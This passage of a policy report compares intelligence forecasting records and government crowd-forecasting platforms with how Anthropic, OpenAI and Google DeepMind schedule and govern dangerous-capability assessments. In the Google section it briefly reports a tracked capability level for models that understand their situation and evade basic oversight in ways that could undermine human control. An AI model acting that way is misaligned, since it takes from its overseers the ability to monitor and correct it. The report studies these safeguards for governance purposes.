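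More frequent estimates would probably not have helped. The agencies had already assessed Cuba in March, and the CIA issued an update that summer. According to Kent, the estimators had received no evidence by September 19 that the Soviet Union had decided to send missiles. They relied instead on the Soviet Union's caution in earlier crises, and Kent later wrote that they could not believe the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake.

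An event trigger did not produce a revision either. Investigators later found about eight reports from observers in Cuba that pointed to the missiles. Kent thought only two or three should have made analysts hesitate, and that even those would have justified only softer wording, such as replacing "highly unlikely" and noting a new uncertainty. He doubted this would have led anyone to act. Kent was defending his own office, and Smith (2007) draws a harsher lesson from the case in *The Perils of Analysis*, that knowing about mental traps isn't enough to avoid them. But Kent's account does show a weakness in any high bar for revision, because several weak signals can arrive without any one of them being strong enough to reopen the forecast.

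The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that missiles were on their way to Cuba. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* credits the discovery of the missiles to his decision to ignore his analysts' advice and press for spy flights over the island. When a forecast rests on thin evidence and an error would be very harmful, gathering more evidence may help more than rewriting the forecast. An AI developer, for example, could commission a new test of a model's abilities when the existing tests leave doubt.

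US intelligence agencies wrote their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons to a deadline, finishing it in about three weeks. Senators had asked for it in September, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

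The late request was a clearer problem than the short schedule. Nobody had commissioned a full estimate earlier, when there was still time to collect better evidence before the vote. A longer schedule would have given the agencies more time to check their sources, but they had believed for years that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the same analysts might well have reached the same conclusion if given six months. A developer that asks for a forecast only when a model is ready for release would also have little time to collect better evidence.

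In 2005 the agencies judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, after receiving new intelligence, they reversed themselves and concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2015 that Iran's coordinated effort had ended by late 2003, although some related work continued until 2009.

The reversal shows that a formal process can make a large revision when strong evidence arrives. It also shows that a description of the present can stay out of date for years, since the halt had happened about four years earlier. The headline was easy to misread because the estimators used "programme" to mean weapon design and secret uranium work. Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which could have supplied material for a bomb, continued. A capability forecast can mislead in the same way if its threshold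 covers only one of several abilities that an attacker needs.

These three cases are famous partly because they were controversial, so they are weak evidence of how often intelligence forecasts are right. Kent claimed that formal estimates had been correct in hundreds of cases. Checking such a claim requires scoring ordinary forecasts as well as notorious ones.

### Scoring ordinary forecasts

An essay published by the CIA argued that scoring all the agency's estimates wouldn't be worth doing. It said that most judgements in an estimate are easy, so a high score would mean as little as a professional baseball team's average against amateurs.

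Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared a Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts with what happened. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa gave probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The finished reports did not include these numbers. Two experts from outside the unit then determined the outcomes.

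The forecasts were very accurate. Of the 1,514 in the main analysis, 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their Brier score, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average frequency of the events. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

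Leaving out vague forecasts could have made these results look better than they should. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had outcomes too ambiguous to score, and another group used words like "could" or "might" that the unit considered too imprecise for a number. The Brier score was worse but still good when Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous cases with partial scores (0.090) and when they counted the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50% (0.097).

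The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75% chance happened about 90% of the time. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's scale cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it.

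Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes consider it less serious than overconfidence because it at least reflects good judgement. But underconfidence, like gradual revision, can delay a safeguard if a developer is waiting for the forecast to reach a set level before introducing it.

The Canadian analysts' forecasts for six months to about a year ahead did not differ significantly in accuracy from their shorter ones, whereas in the geopolitical tournament accuracy fell steadily the further ahead people forecast. The two results are compatible because the tournament followed the same questions as their deadlines approached, while the analysts made different forecasts for different periods and may have looked further ahead only when they felt sure. Mandel and Barnes also note that a longer window gives a predicted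 event more time to happen. We can't tell from these results how accurate the analysts would have been at five years ahead, the distance at which the Soviet missile forecasts failed.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The researchers could score 2,013 of them after translating the words into numbers, and these again showed very good calibration with some underconfidence. The follow-up also tested the objection that intelligence forecasts score well because they are easy. The "key judgements" that reports present most prominently were as accurate as the rest. This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because the analysts still chose what to forecast and a prominent judgement can be easy.

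### Who should own the estimate

US practice keeps policymakers out of the analysis. A CIA description of the process presents this as a way to protect the intelligence agencies' independence. The argument for excluding policymakers is that people tend to forecast what suits their plans, and the Soviet estimates contain good examples.

In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million men. The US estimate was 4.3 million, so the CIA's director ordered a review. The American army, navy and air force each submitted a figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the total was higher than the original estimate. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify the details, which they often couldn't, and the agencies accepted that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct. Garthoff thinks the CIA had the best record of any agency, partly because it had no forces of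 its own to promote.

Independent analysts didn't always influence policy. In April 1950 CIA analysts judged that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet Union to attack. NSC 68, the document that shaped early US Cold War strategy, used the agency's figure for the number of bombs but not this judgement. Two months later the CIA dropped the judgement under pressure from other agencies.

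Policymakers can also choose the forecast they prefer. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites postmortems which found that John F. Kennedy believed the air force's high missile numbers over the official ones. Recorded dissents make this easier, but suppressing them would have hidden useful information. No agency's dissents were reliably better than the others'. Army and navy analysts were closer to the truth than the CIA during the missile gap. In 1964 the air force was closer, though its forecast of 600 to 900 ICBMs by 1970 was still much too low.

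Separating forecasters from their own side's decisions also makes it hard for them to predict how others will respond to those decisions. Garthoff argues that the estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to American weapons.

In the Cuban case, the estimate legally belonged to McCone as the CIA's director, and the other agencies could disagree with him but not outvote him. He did not write the analysis, but he was responsible for it and was senior enough to press for new evidence when he doubted it. A developer could adopt a similar compromise by leaving the forecast to an independent team and requiring one executive to respond to it in writing, whether by starting a safeguard, ordering more tests or explaining why neither is necessary.

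### Where the comparison with AI fails

American estimators had to infer the plans of a government that was hiding them, and in the 1960s they misjudged what it wanted. An AI developer should be less likely to make that mistake, because it knows how much computing power it has bought and which models it intends to train.

In another respect, the developer's task is harder. Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but the estimator doesn't, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from facts that nobody knows yet. A Soviet official could have told the CIA how many missiles a set of new silos would hold. Before training a model, nobody at an AI company can say with the same certainty what it will be able to do, and testers may miss some of its abilities even after training.

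The pressures also differ, because an air force that wants more bombers has a reason to expect a large enemy force, while a developer with a product to release should worry more about forecasts that are too low.

The comparison works better for a government trying to forecast what foreign companies will build. The government has to infer their plans and computing power from outside, as the CIA did with Soviet missiles. It may get less warning than the CIA did, because satellites could photograph a silo under construction, whereas a company can improve a model through better training methods without building anything that satellites could see.

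## What happened when governments ran crowd forecasts inside

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies began running a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60%. The price can change with every trade, so the market's forecasts can be updated more often than the agencies' formal estimates.

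A US defence research agency had launched an earlier market in geopolitical events in 2003, but quickly shut it down after people objected to betting on national security (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*). The new market used points instead of money and ran on a classified network. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade on it. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

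Very few of those forecasts reached decision-makers. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its life. IARPA, the research agency that also ran the forecasting tournament, had helped build the market and needed another office to take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the formal estimates, accepted the job and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

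### Comparing the market with analysts' reports

A comparison published in 2018 found the market more accurate than analysts' written reports. The researchers took 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each written jointly by experts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. Between one and four of these analysts answered each question.

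If an event that happens counts as 100% and one that doesn't counts as 0%, the market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. Traders had more recent information because the researchers posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent news, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also no larger on questions posted longer after the reports. Neither source was well calibrated. Of 15 events that the market rated about 70% likely, only four happened.

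The main objection is that turning prose into numbers put the reports at a disadvantage. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates of what the report meant differed by at least 50 points. A critic who reanalysed the data found that these estimates tended to follow the readers' own opinions, which they had given just before opening each report. Those opinions were about as accurate as the market, even though each reader worked alone. So the reports may have looked worse partly because readers made errors in converting them to numbers. Traders could also choose which questions to answer, while analysts usually have to write about the topics they are given.

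The researchers had already argued that asking analysts for numbers would be unfair too, because analysts don't normally forecast that way. The critic proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions directly. Without such a test, the comparison is weak evidence that crowds forecast better than experts, but stronger evidence that written forecasts are hard to act on. If experienced analysts can read the same report and reach estimates 50 points apart, the officials who receive it probably can too.

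### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. Its forecasters enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and use only public information. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. About 200 took part each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at any time.

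Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar had a clear owner, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office works on standards for British intelligence analysis. It had grown to 2,000 forecasters by the time INFER (2023), an American platform, announced that the two platforms would ask identical questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Ciocca and colleagues call Cosmic Bazaar a success, but participation figures don't show whether its forecasts affected decisions. The platform's status in 2026 is unclear.

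INFER opened to the public in 2022. A University of Maryland laboratory that works for the US Department of Defense ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended about $8 million over two years for INFER and another platform. The team planned to add an internal site for government staff.

INFER asked people to revise their forecasts several times a month (INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022)). Staff sent officials a summary every quarter, plus alerts when the crowd's view changed sharply (INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022)). But a platform that accepts revisions at any time can still hold many old forecasts. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reports that just over 60% of forecasters revised at least one forecast that year, so nearly 40% revised none.

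AI was among INFER's main subjects from the start. Its topics included American competitiveness in AI, the future of generative AI and the effect of AI on misinformation. These matter to governments, but they differ from the question of when a model will cross a danger threshold.

RAND took over the platform in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That year, forecasters answered questions about China's ability to make advanced chip-making tools, and RAND researchers planned to use the answers in proposals for US policy on AI (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed. According to its archive, forecasters made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, including those from INFER and an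 earlier platform at Georgetown University.

### Why officials didn't use the forecasts

The best evidence on this comes from Samotin and colleagues, who interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They asked how new crowd-forecasting projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
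| Analysts' incentives, or no office in charge | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the platform | 8% |
| Distrust of an unfamiliar method | 8% |

The researchers found most of these people through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, so the percentages may not hold for intelligence staff in general. The percentages are also based on what people believed had gone wrong, and those beliefs could be mistaken.

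Analysts had little to gain from citing the market and something to lose. One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a permanent record of their mistakes. Another pointed out that the market gave junior and senior analysts' views the same weight. A third, a former analyst, had assumed the traders were colleagues without enough to do.

The market's lack of a named customer is evident from its history as well as from the interviews, since two organisations in turn declined to run it. Ciocca and colleagues say several earlier American programmes had the same problem, improving forecasting methods without a clear user in mind. This is their interpretation, and one of the three, Michael Horowitz, also worked on the interview study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

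Some interviewees thought the questions were the problem. One said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another complained that the platforms favoured what was easy to measure over what policymakers needed to know. This could explain why better accuracy alone didn't attract more users.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials ignored the forecasts because they came without explanations. Only two of the 25 interviewees named distrust of the method as an obstacle. But when the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how the crowd had produced it, and some wanted its evidence or its track record. INFER similarly found that officials valued the reasons behind a forecast at least as much as the number, though it had an interest in saying its product was useful. The 2018 comparison hints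 at why reasons help, because readers apparently learned from a report's analysis even when its conclusion was wrong. In 37 cases, a reader finished a report and moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from its conclusion, and in 32 of them the new forecast was more accurate.

### Asking what a decision would change

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to show officials what their choices would change by answering conditional questions, such as how the expected dates for an AI capability would shift under different levels of investment or different diplomatic strategies. They claim that officials neglect forecasts without this information. This is their judgement and isn't based on a survey, but it is consistent with the complaints in the interviews.

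Suppose a developer needs six months to build protections for its model weights, and wants them ready before AI can break into a well-defended company network without human help. In January 2027 it asks two forecasters when AI will be able to do this, and both give a median date of 2029. The developer can't tell from those medians whether to start building the protections immediately or in July.

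A more useful question is "If we delay Y by six months, how likely is X to arrive first?" Delaying the start from January to July moves the finish from the end of June to the end of December, so the developer needs the chance that X arrives by each of those dates.

| | X arrives first if work starts now | X arrives first if work starts in July | Risk added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
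| Second forecaster | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

If the delay would save $2 million, and X arriving before Y would cause $20 million of harm on average, the developer should start now if the delay raises the risk of that happening by more than 10 percentage points. The delay would add $4 million of expected harm by the first forecaster's numbers, so the work should start now, but only $0.8 million by the second's, so it can wait. The two forecasters gave the same answer to the original question, but their forecasts lead to different decisions.

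The new question also covers factors that a forecast of X alone leaves out. Y might be late. If there is an even chance that it takes nine months instead of six, and the first forecaster gives X a 20% chance of arriving by the end of September, then the risk from starting now is 15%, not 10%. The delay might also bring X forward, for instance if the developer moves the engineers to training the next model. If that raised the chance of X by December from 30% to 35%, the delay would add 5 points more than the table suggests.

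Conditional questions can mislead if forecasters treat the decision as evidence about the risk. A forecaster who reads "if the developer delays Y" may assume that the developer would delay only after reassuring test results, and so lower their estimate of the danger. The delay would then look safer than it is. The developer can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss today decides whether to delay Y, so that the choice carries no information about the risk.

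These forecasts are easier to score than many conditional forecasts. If building Y doesn't affect when X arrives, the developer can score the forecasts for June and December whichever option it chooses.

### Getting a rolling forecast used

Decision-makers can't respond to every small change in a rolling forecast, so somebody has to decide which changes to report. INFER sent alerts when the crowd's view shifted significantly, but a large shift doesn't always matter. In the example above, a rise from 20 to 40 points in the risk added by delay changes nothing, because the work should already have started. A rise from 8 to 12 points crosses the 10-point line, so the person who can approve the work should hear about it that day. To set the alert, forecasters therefore need to know the decision, its cost and the harm it would prevent, and they can learn this only from the people who will decide.

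Even a prompt alert may arrive after the budget is fixed. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman suggest timing briefings to fit policymakers' planning cycles. Their method starts with a few scenarios, lists signs that each is coming true, and keeps the forecasting questions whose answers would be most useful. When an answer contradicts one of the assumptions, the planners revisit the scenarios. The forecasts can change daily between scheduled briefings.

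Someone also has to be obliged to respond to the forecasts. Sixty percent of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Many preferred to find a senior official who wanted the forecasts and controlled a budget. Relying on such an official may be a quicker way to start, but the programme can end when that person changes jobs.

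Letting users write the questions may be a simpler way to get forecasts used. In 2025 the Swedish government began operating Glimt, a crowd-forecasting platform on which Ukrainian government analysts pose questions related to their country's defence, according to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*. Hypermind supplies the software, so its description is also promotional. Still, unlike the American market, Glimt has had people waiting for its answers from the start.

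## What the labs' published rules require

AI developers' safety policies name people who must respond to test results but require very little forecasting, whereas government forecasting platforms produced many forecasts that nobody had to act on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each promised or planned to forecast dangerous capabilities, but by July 2026 they had dropped or weakened most of those plans. None of their policies at that point required anyone to publish a probability that a model would cross a threshold by a given date.

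The labs often change their policies. Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The changes most relevant to this report concern what triggers a new assessment, how long the company can go without one, how far ahead it has to look and who decides.

### Anthropic's move from test dates to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required dangerous-capability tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute a dangerous model would need. If a model fell just below the warning level, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the dangerous level.

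In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under these rules and listed several cases where it hadn't fully followed them. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic also couldn't make the confident predictions that the sixfold buffer required. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

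The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The longer interval also doubled the time in which better prompts and tools could improve a model before anyone retested it.

By May 2025 Anthropic was using a preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A model needed one if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

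Each full assessment had to include informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round. The predicted scores could then be checked against the actual ones. Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts until they were reliable enough for judging risk. Under the policy, if a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could allow less than the usual fourfold growth until stronger safeguards were ready.

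In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes a new model when it comes out, a Risk Report assesses the danger from all the company's public models together, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Anthropic must explain in each report whether it thinks its models have crossed any thresholds and whether their benefits justify the risks.

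Anthropic's new policy requires it to describe how it will keep monitoring and reducing risks, but not to forecast test results. Anthropic also publishes a separate roadmap of goals for its safeguards, so outsiders can see which safeguards it plans to build but not when it expects to need them. One threshold, for automated AI research, still involves a forecast. Anthropic will treat its models as having crossed it if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

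### How old a Risk Report can be

Since July 2026, each of Anthropic's Risk Reports has had a coverage date, the day on which its description of the company's models and safeguards must be complete. The date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced it so that staff could write a thorough report without having to add last-minute changes.

If a Risk Report covers Anthropic as of January 1 and comes out on January 31, the next one is due by the end of July. A slightly better model that Anthropic releases on January 2 may therefore not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months, although it may have a system card much sooner.

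Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis, outside the normal cycle, when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

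The policy doesn't say how quickly Anthropic must make that determination. If staff start using a model on January 2 and conclude on March 1 that it poses much greater risks, the analysis is due by March 31. Anthropic could meet that deadline even if the public didn't learn of the risks until almost three months after staff started using the model.

### Who approves Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what to do about training and release. They must promptly share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Under the 2025 policy, they had to inform both before a deployment.

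The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway (known as marginal risk). Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. If the trust doesn't demand one, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

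The new policy also drops the implied promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report the company's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. The new rules may make Anthropic's assessments more candid, but they also commit the company to less.

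Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more positive, partly because the reports cover internal models and explain Anthropic's reasoning. They still worry that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out. An annual outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### OpenAI's monthly forecasts and what remains of them

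The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) was the most explicit about forecasting. In it, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures. A dedicated Preparedness team had to make the forecasts and include them in a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel drawn from across the company.

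OpenAI also planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. If it forecast that a model would reach the "high" risk level, it had to tighten security before the model reached that level. The plan assigned responsibility for the forecasts, set a monthly schedule and required action based on them. It didn't specify how far ahead to forecast, or require OpenAI to publish the forecasts or compare them with what happened.

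Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), releases trigger most testing. The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. They also apply when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it.

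OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and that new reasoning methods could unlock abilities with less training. A trigger based on computation would miss some of those gains, which may be why OpenAI dropped the doubling rule. It also dropped the monthly report, but didn't include this in its list of twelve main changes to the framework, though the list did include a lower priority for safety drills.

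OpenAI's rules still refer to forecasting in some places. OpenAI will test a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach "critical", the most dangerous level, the model needs extra protection while it is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group also recommends longer-term investments that future models are likely to require.

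These clauses cover how OpenAI should use a forecast, but they don't require anyone to make one on a schedule. A team that had stopped forecasting could still comply with most of them, because it would have no forecast to respond to.

OpenAI will judge that a model has reached the critical level for AI self-improvement if either of two indicators is met. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A company that relied on the lagging indicator could confirm that it had reached the critical level only after months of very fast progress.

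OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August it applied that framework's critical threshold to a new model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

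The newer framework requires OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip an update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the European code OpenAI follows, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. In Europe, it must also update a report when it has good reason to think its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. It may run lighter tests between full assessments.

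OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks might fail. This is useful because somebody can monitor those conditions, but listing them doesn't show how likely they are to occur before a safeguard is ready.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind (2024) initially aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its "early warning evaluations" were meant to detect when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing, with a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level without them. It also intended to forecast when models would reach the critical levels.

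In February 2025, after less than a year, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the numbers with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Its plans for future work no longer included forecasting when models would reach critical levels. However, the new version was clearer about who was responsible, listing three internal councils that might approve the response to an alarm.

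In the April 2026 version of its rules, Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It checks later versions of the model for material changes, typically after each new round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes short versions of the early-warning tests. A later version needs another full assessment before release only if its abilities have materially improved and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

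Google still uses alert thresholds, which it describes as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. But the date of the next full assessment depends on when Google releases or materially improves a model, so nobody can calculate from the policy how wide the safety buffer has to be. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from dangerous, the company can move the threshold.

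Moving an alert makes sense if it was too cautious. But a company under pressure to release a model could also move an alert to silence it, so it matters who approves the change. The 2025 version named councils, while the 2026 version refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

The 2026 version also introduces tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of the severe harm associated with critical levels. One applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google will then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. Reaching a tracked level could also be an early sign that a model is approaching a critical level, but Google hasn't said how much warning it expects tracked levels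 to give.

### The latest rules compared

The table covers the latest versions of these policies published by July 2026.

| | What triggers an assessment or update | Regular interval | How far ahead it must look | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal one poses much greater risk | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No set horizon | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
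| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release of a frontier model, a major new agent or a significant change | None for tests | No set horizon, but forecasts can bring tests and safeguards forward | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse it |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | In Europe, good reason to think the case for accepting the risk has failed | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | No set horizon, but OpenAI must list conditions that could undermine its case | Leadership, as above; the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees risk for the EU |
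| Google, April 2026 | First external release, or a material improvement in a later version | None for tests | Until the next assessment, which has no fixed date | An unnamed "governance function" |

METR found that nine of the twelve policies in its 2025 survey, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, addressed how often to test. The nine include Google DeepMind's policy, which had already replaced its numbers with "regularly", so a policy could be counted without setting a deadline. Naver's quarterly target is more specific than the current testing rules at OpenAI and Google.

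The time between reports affects how far ahead each forecast must extend. A government that relied on Anthropic's Risk Reports to start work on a safeguard that takes six months to put in place would need forecasts extending 13 months past the coverage date: six months for the safeguard, six until the next report and one for the delay before publication. Anthropic's managers can see newer evidence at any time, but governments and the public may have to wait for the next report.

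### Scoring what companies have promised

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could raise their scores substantially by copying one another.

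Companies scored particularly low on analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the study closest to forecasting. The median was 17%, and a combination of the best practices would have earned only 39%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which could give someone outside the safety team the job of checking that team's work.

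The researchers scored written promises, so a company with vague rules and excellent tests would score poorly. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google policies, but a problem the researchers found remains in those versions. Companies often reserve the right to act "as appropriate", which makes it hard for outsiders to predict a decision or tell whether a company has broken a promise.

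Under a trigger such as "significantly more capable", somebody must notice a large improvement before the rule requires the assessment that would measure it. If the usual benchmarks are saturated, or testers haven't found the best way to use a model, its improvement may look small and the full assessment may never start. Google's checks after post-training reduce this risk, but they rely partly on general benchmarks. With a deadline for the next full assessment, labs would catch some improvements the checks miss.

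### Whether deadlines lead to rushed tests

Anthropic's experience is the main argument against short, fixed intervals. Anthropic says the three-day delay in 2024 let its teams draw out more of the models' abilities and produce better tests. A rushed test can be worse than a late one if it misses a dangerous ability and the company relies on the result for months.

The evidence for a six-month interval is weak, however. A three-day delay doesn't show that teams needed three more months, and Anthropic didn't say that the deadline caused the gaps in its elicitation. Anthropic could also have kept the quarterly deadline and hired more testers, or run fewer tests each time.

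OpenAI reduces this conflict by running automated tests on every model its framework covers and adding slower studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by human experts, when the advisory group wants more evidence. A developer could follow the theory of expensive observations by putting the automated tests on a short fixed schedule and giving the slower studies more time.

The objection to rushed tests also applies less to frequent forecasts. A laboratory study may take months, but a forecaster can revise a probability in an afternoon when a new score comes out. OpenAI's 2023 plan reflected this difference by calling for a monthly report without requiring a full set of new tests each month.

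A fixed date also lets people see when a company misses it. Anthropic had to admit that it was three days late because its policy set a three-month deadline. Google intends to run its tests "regularly", so people can't tell whether one is late.

### Limits that move step by step

A numerical limit on how capable models may become would also make triggers less vague. Companies would agree on the limit and change it over time, but before each change they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate.

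One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of n words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, that nobody will go below a perplexity of 6 on a certain set of texts until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough, and then move the limit to 5.

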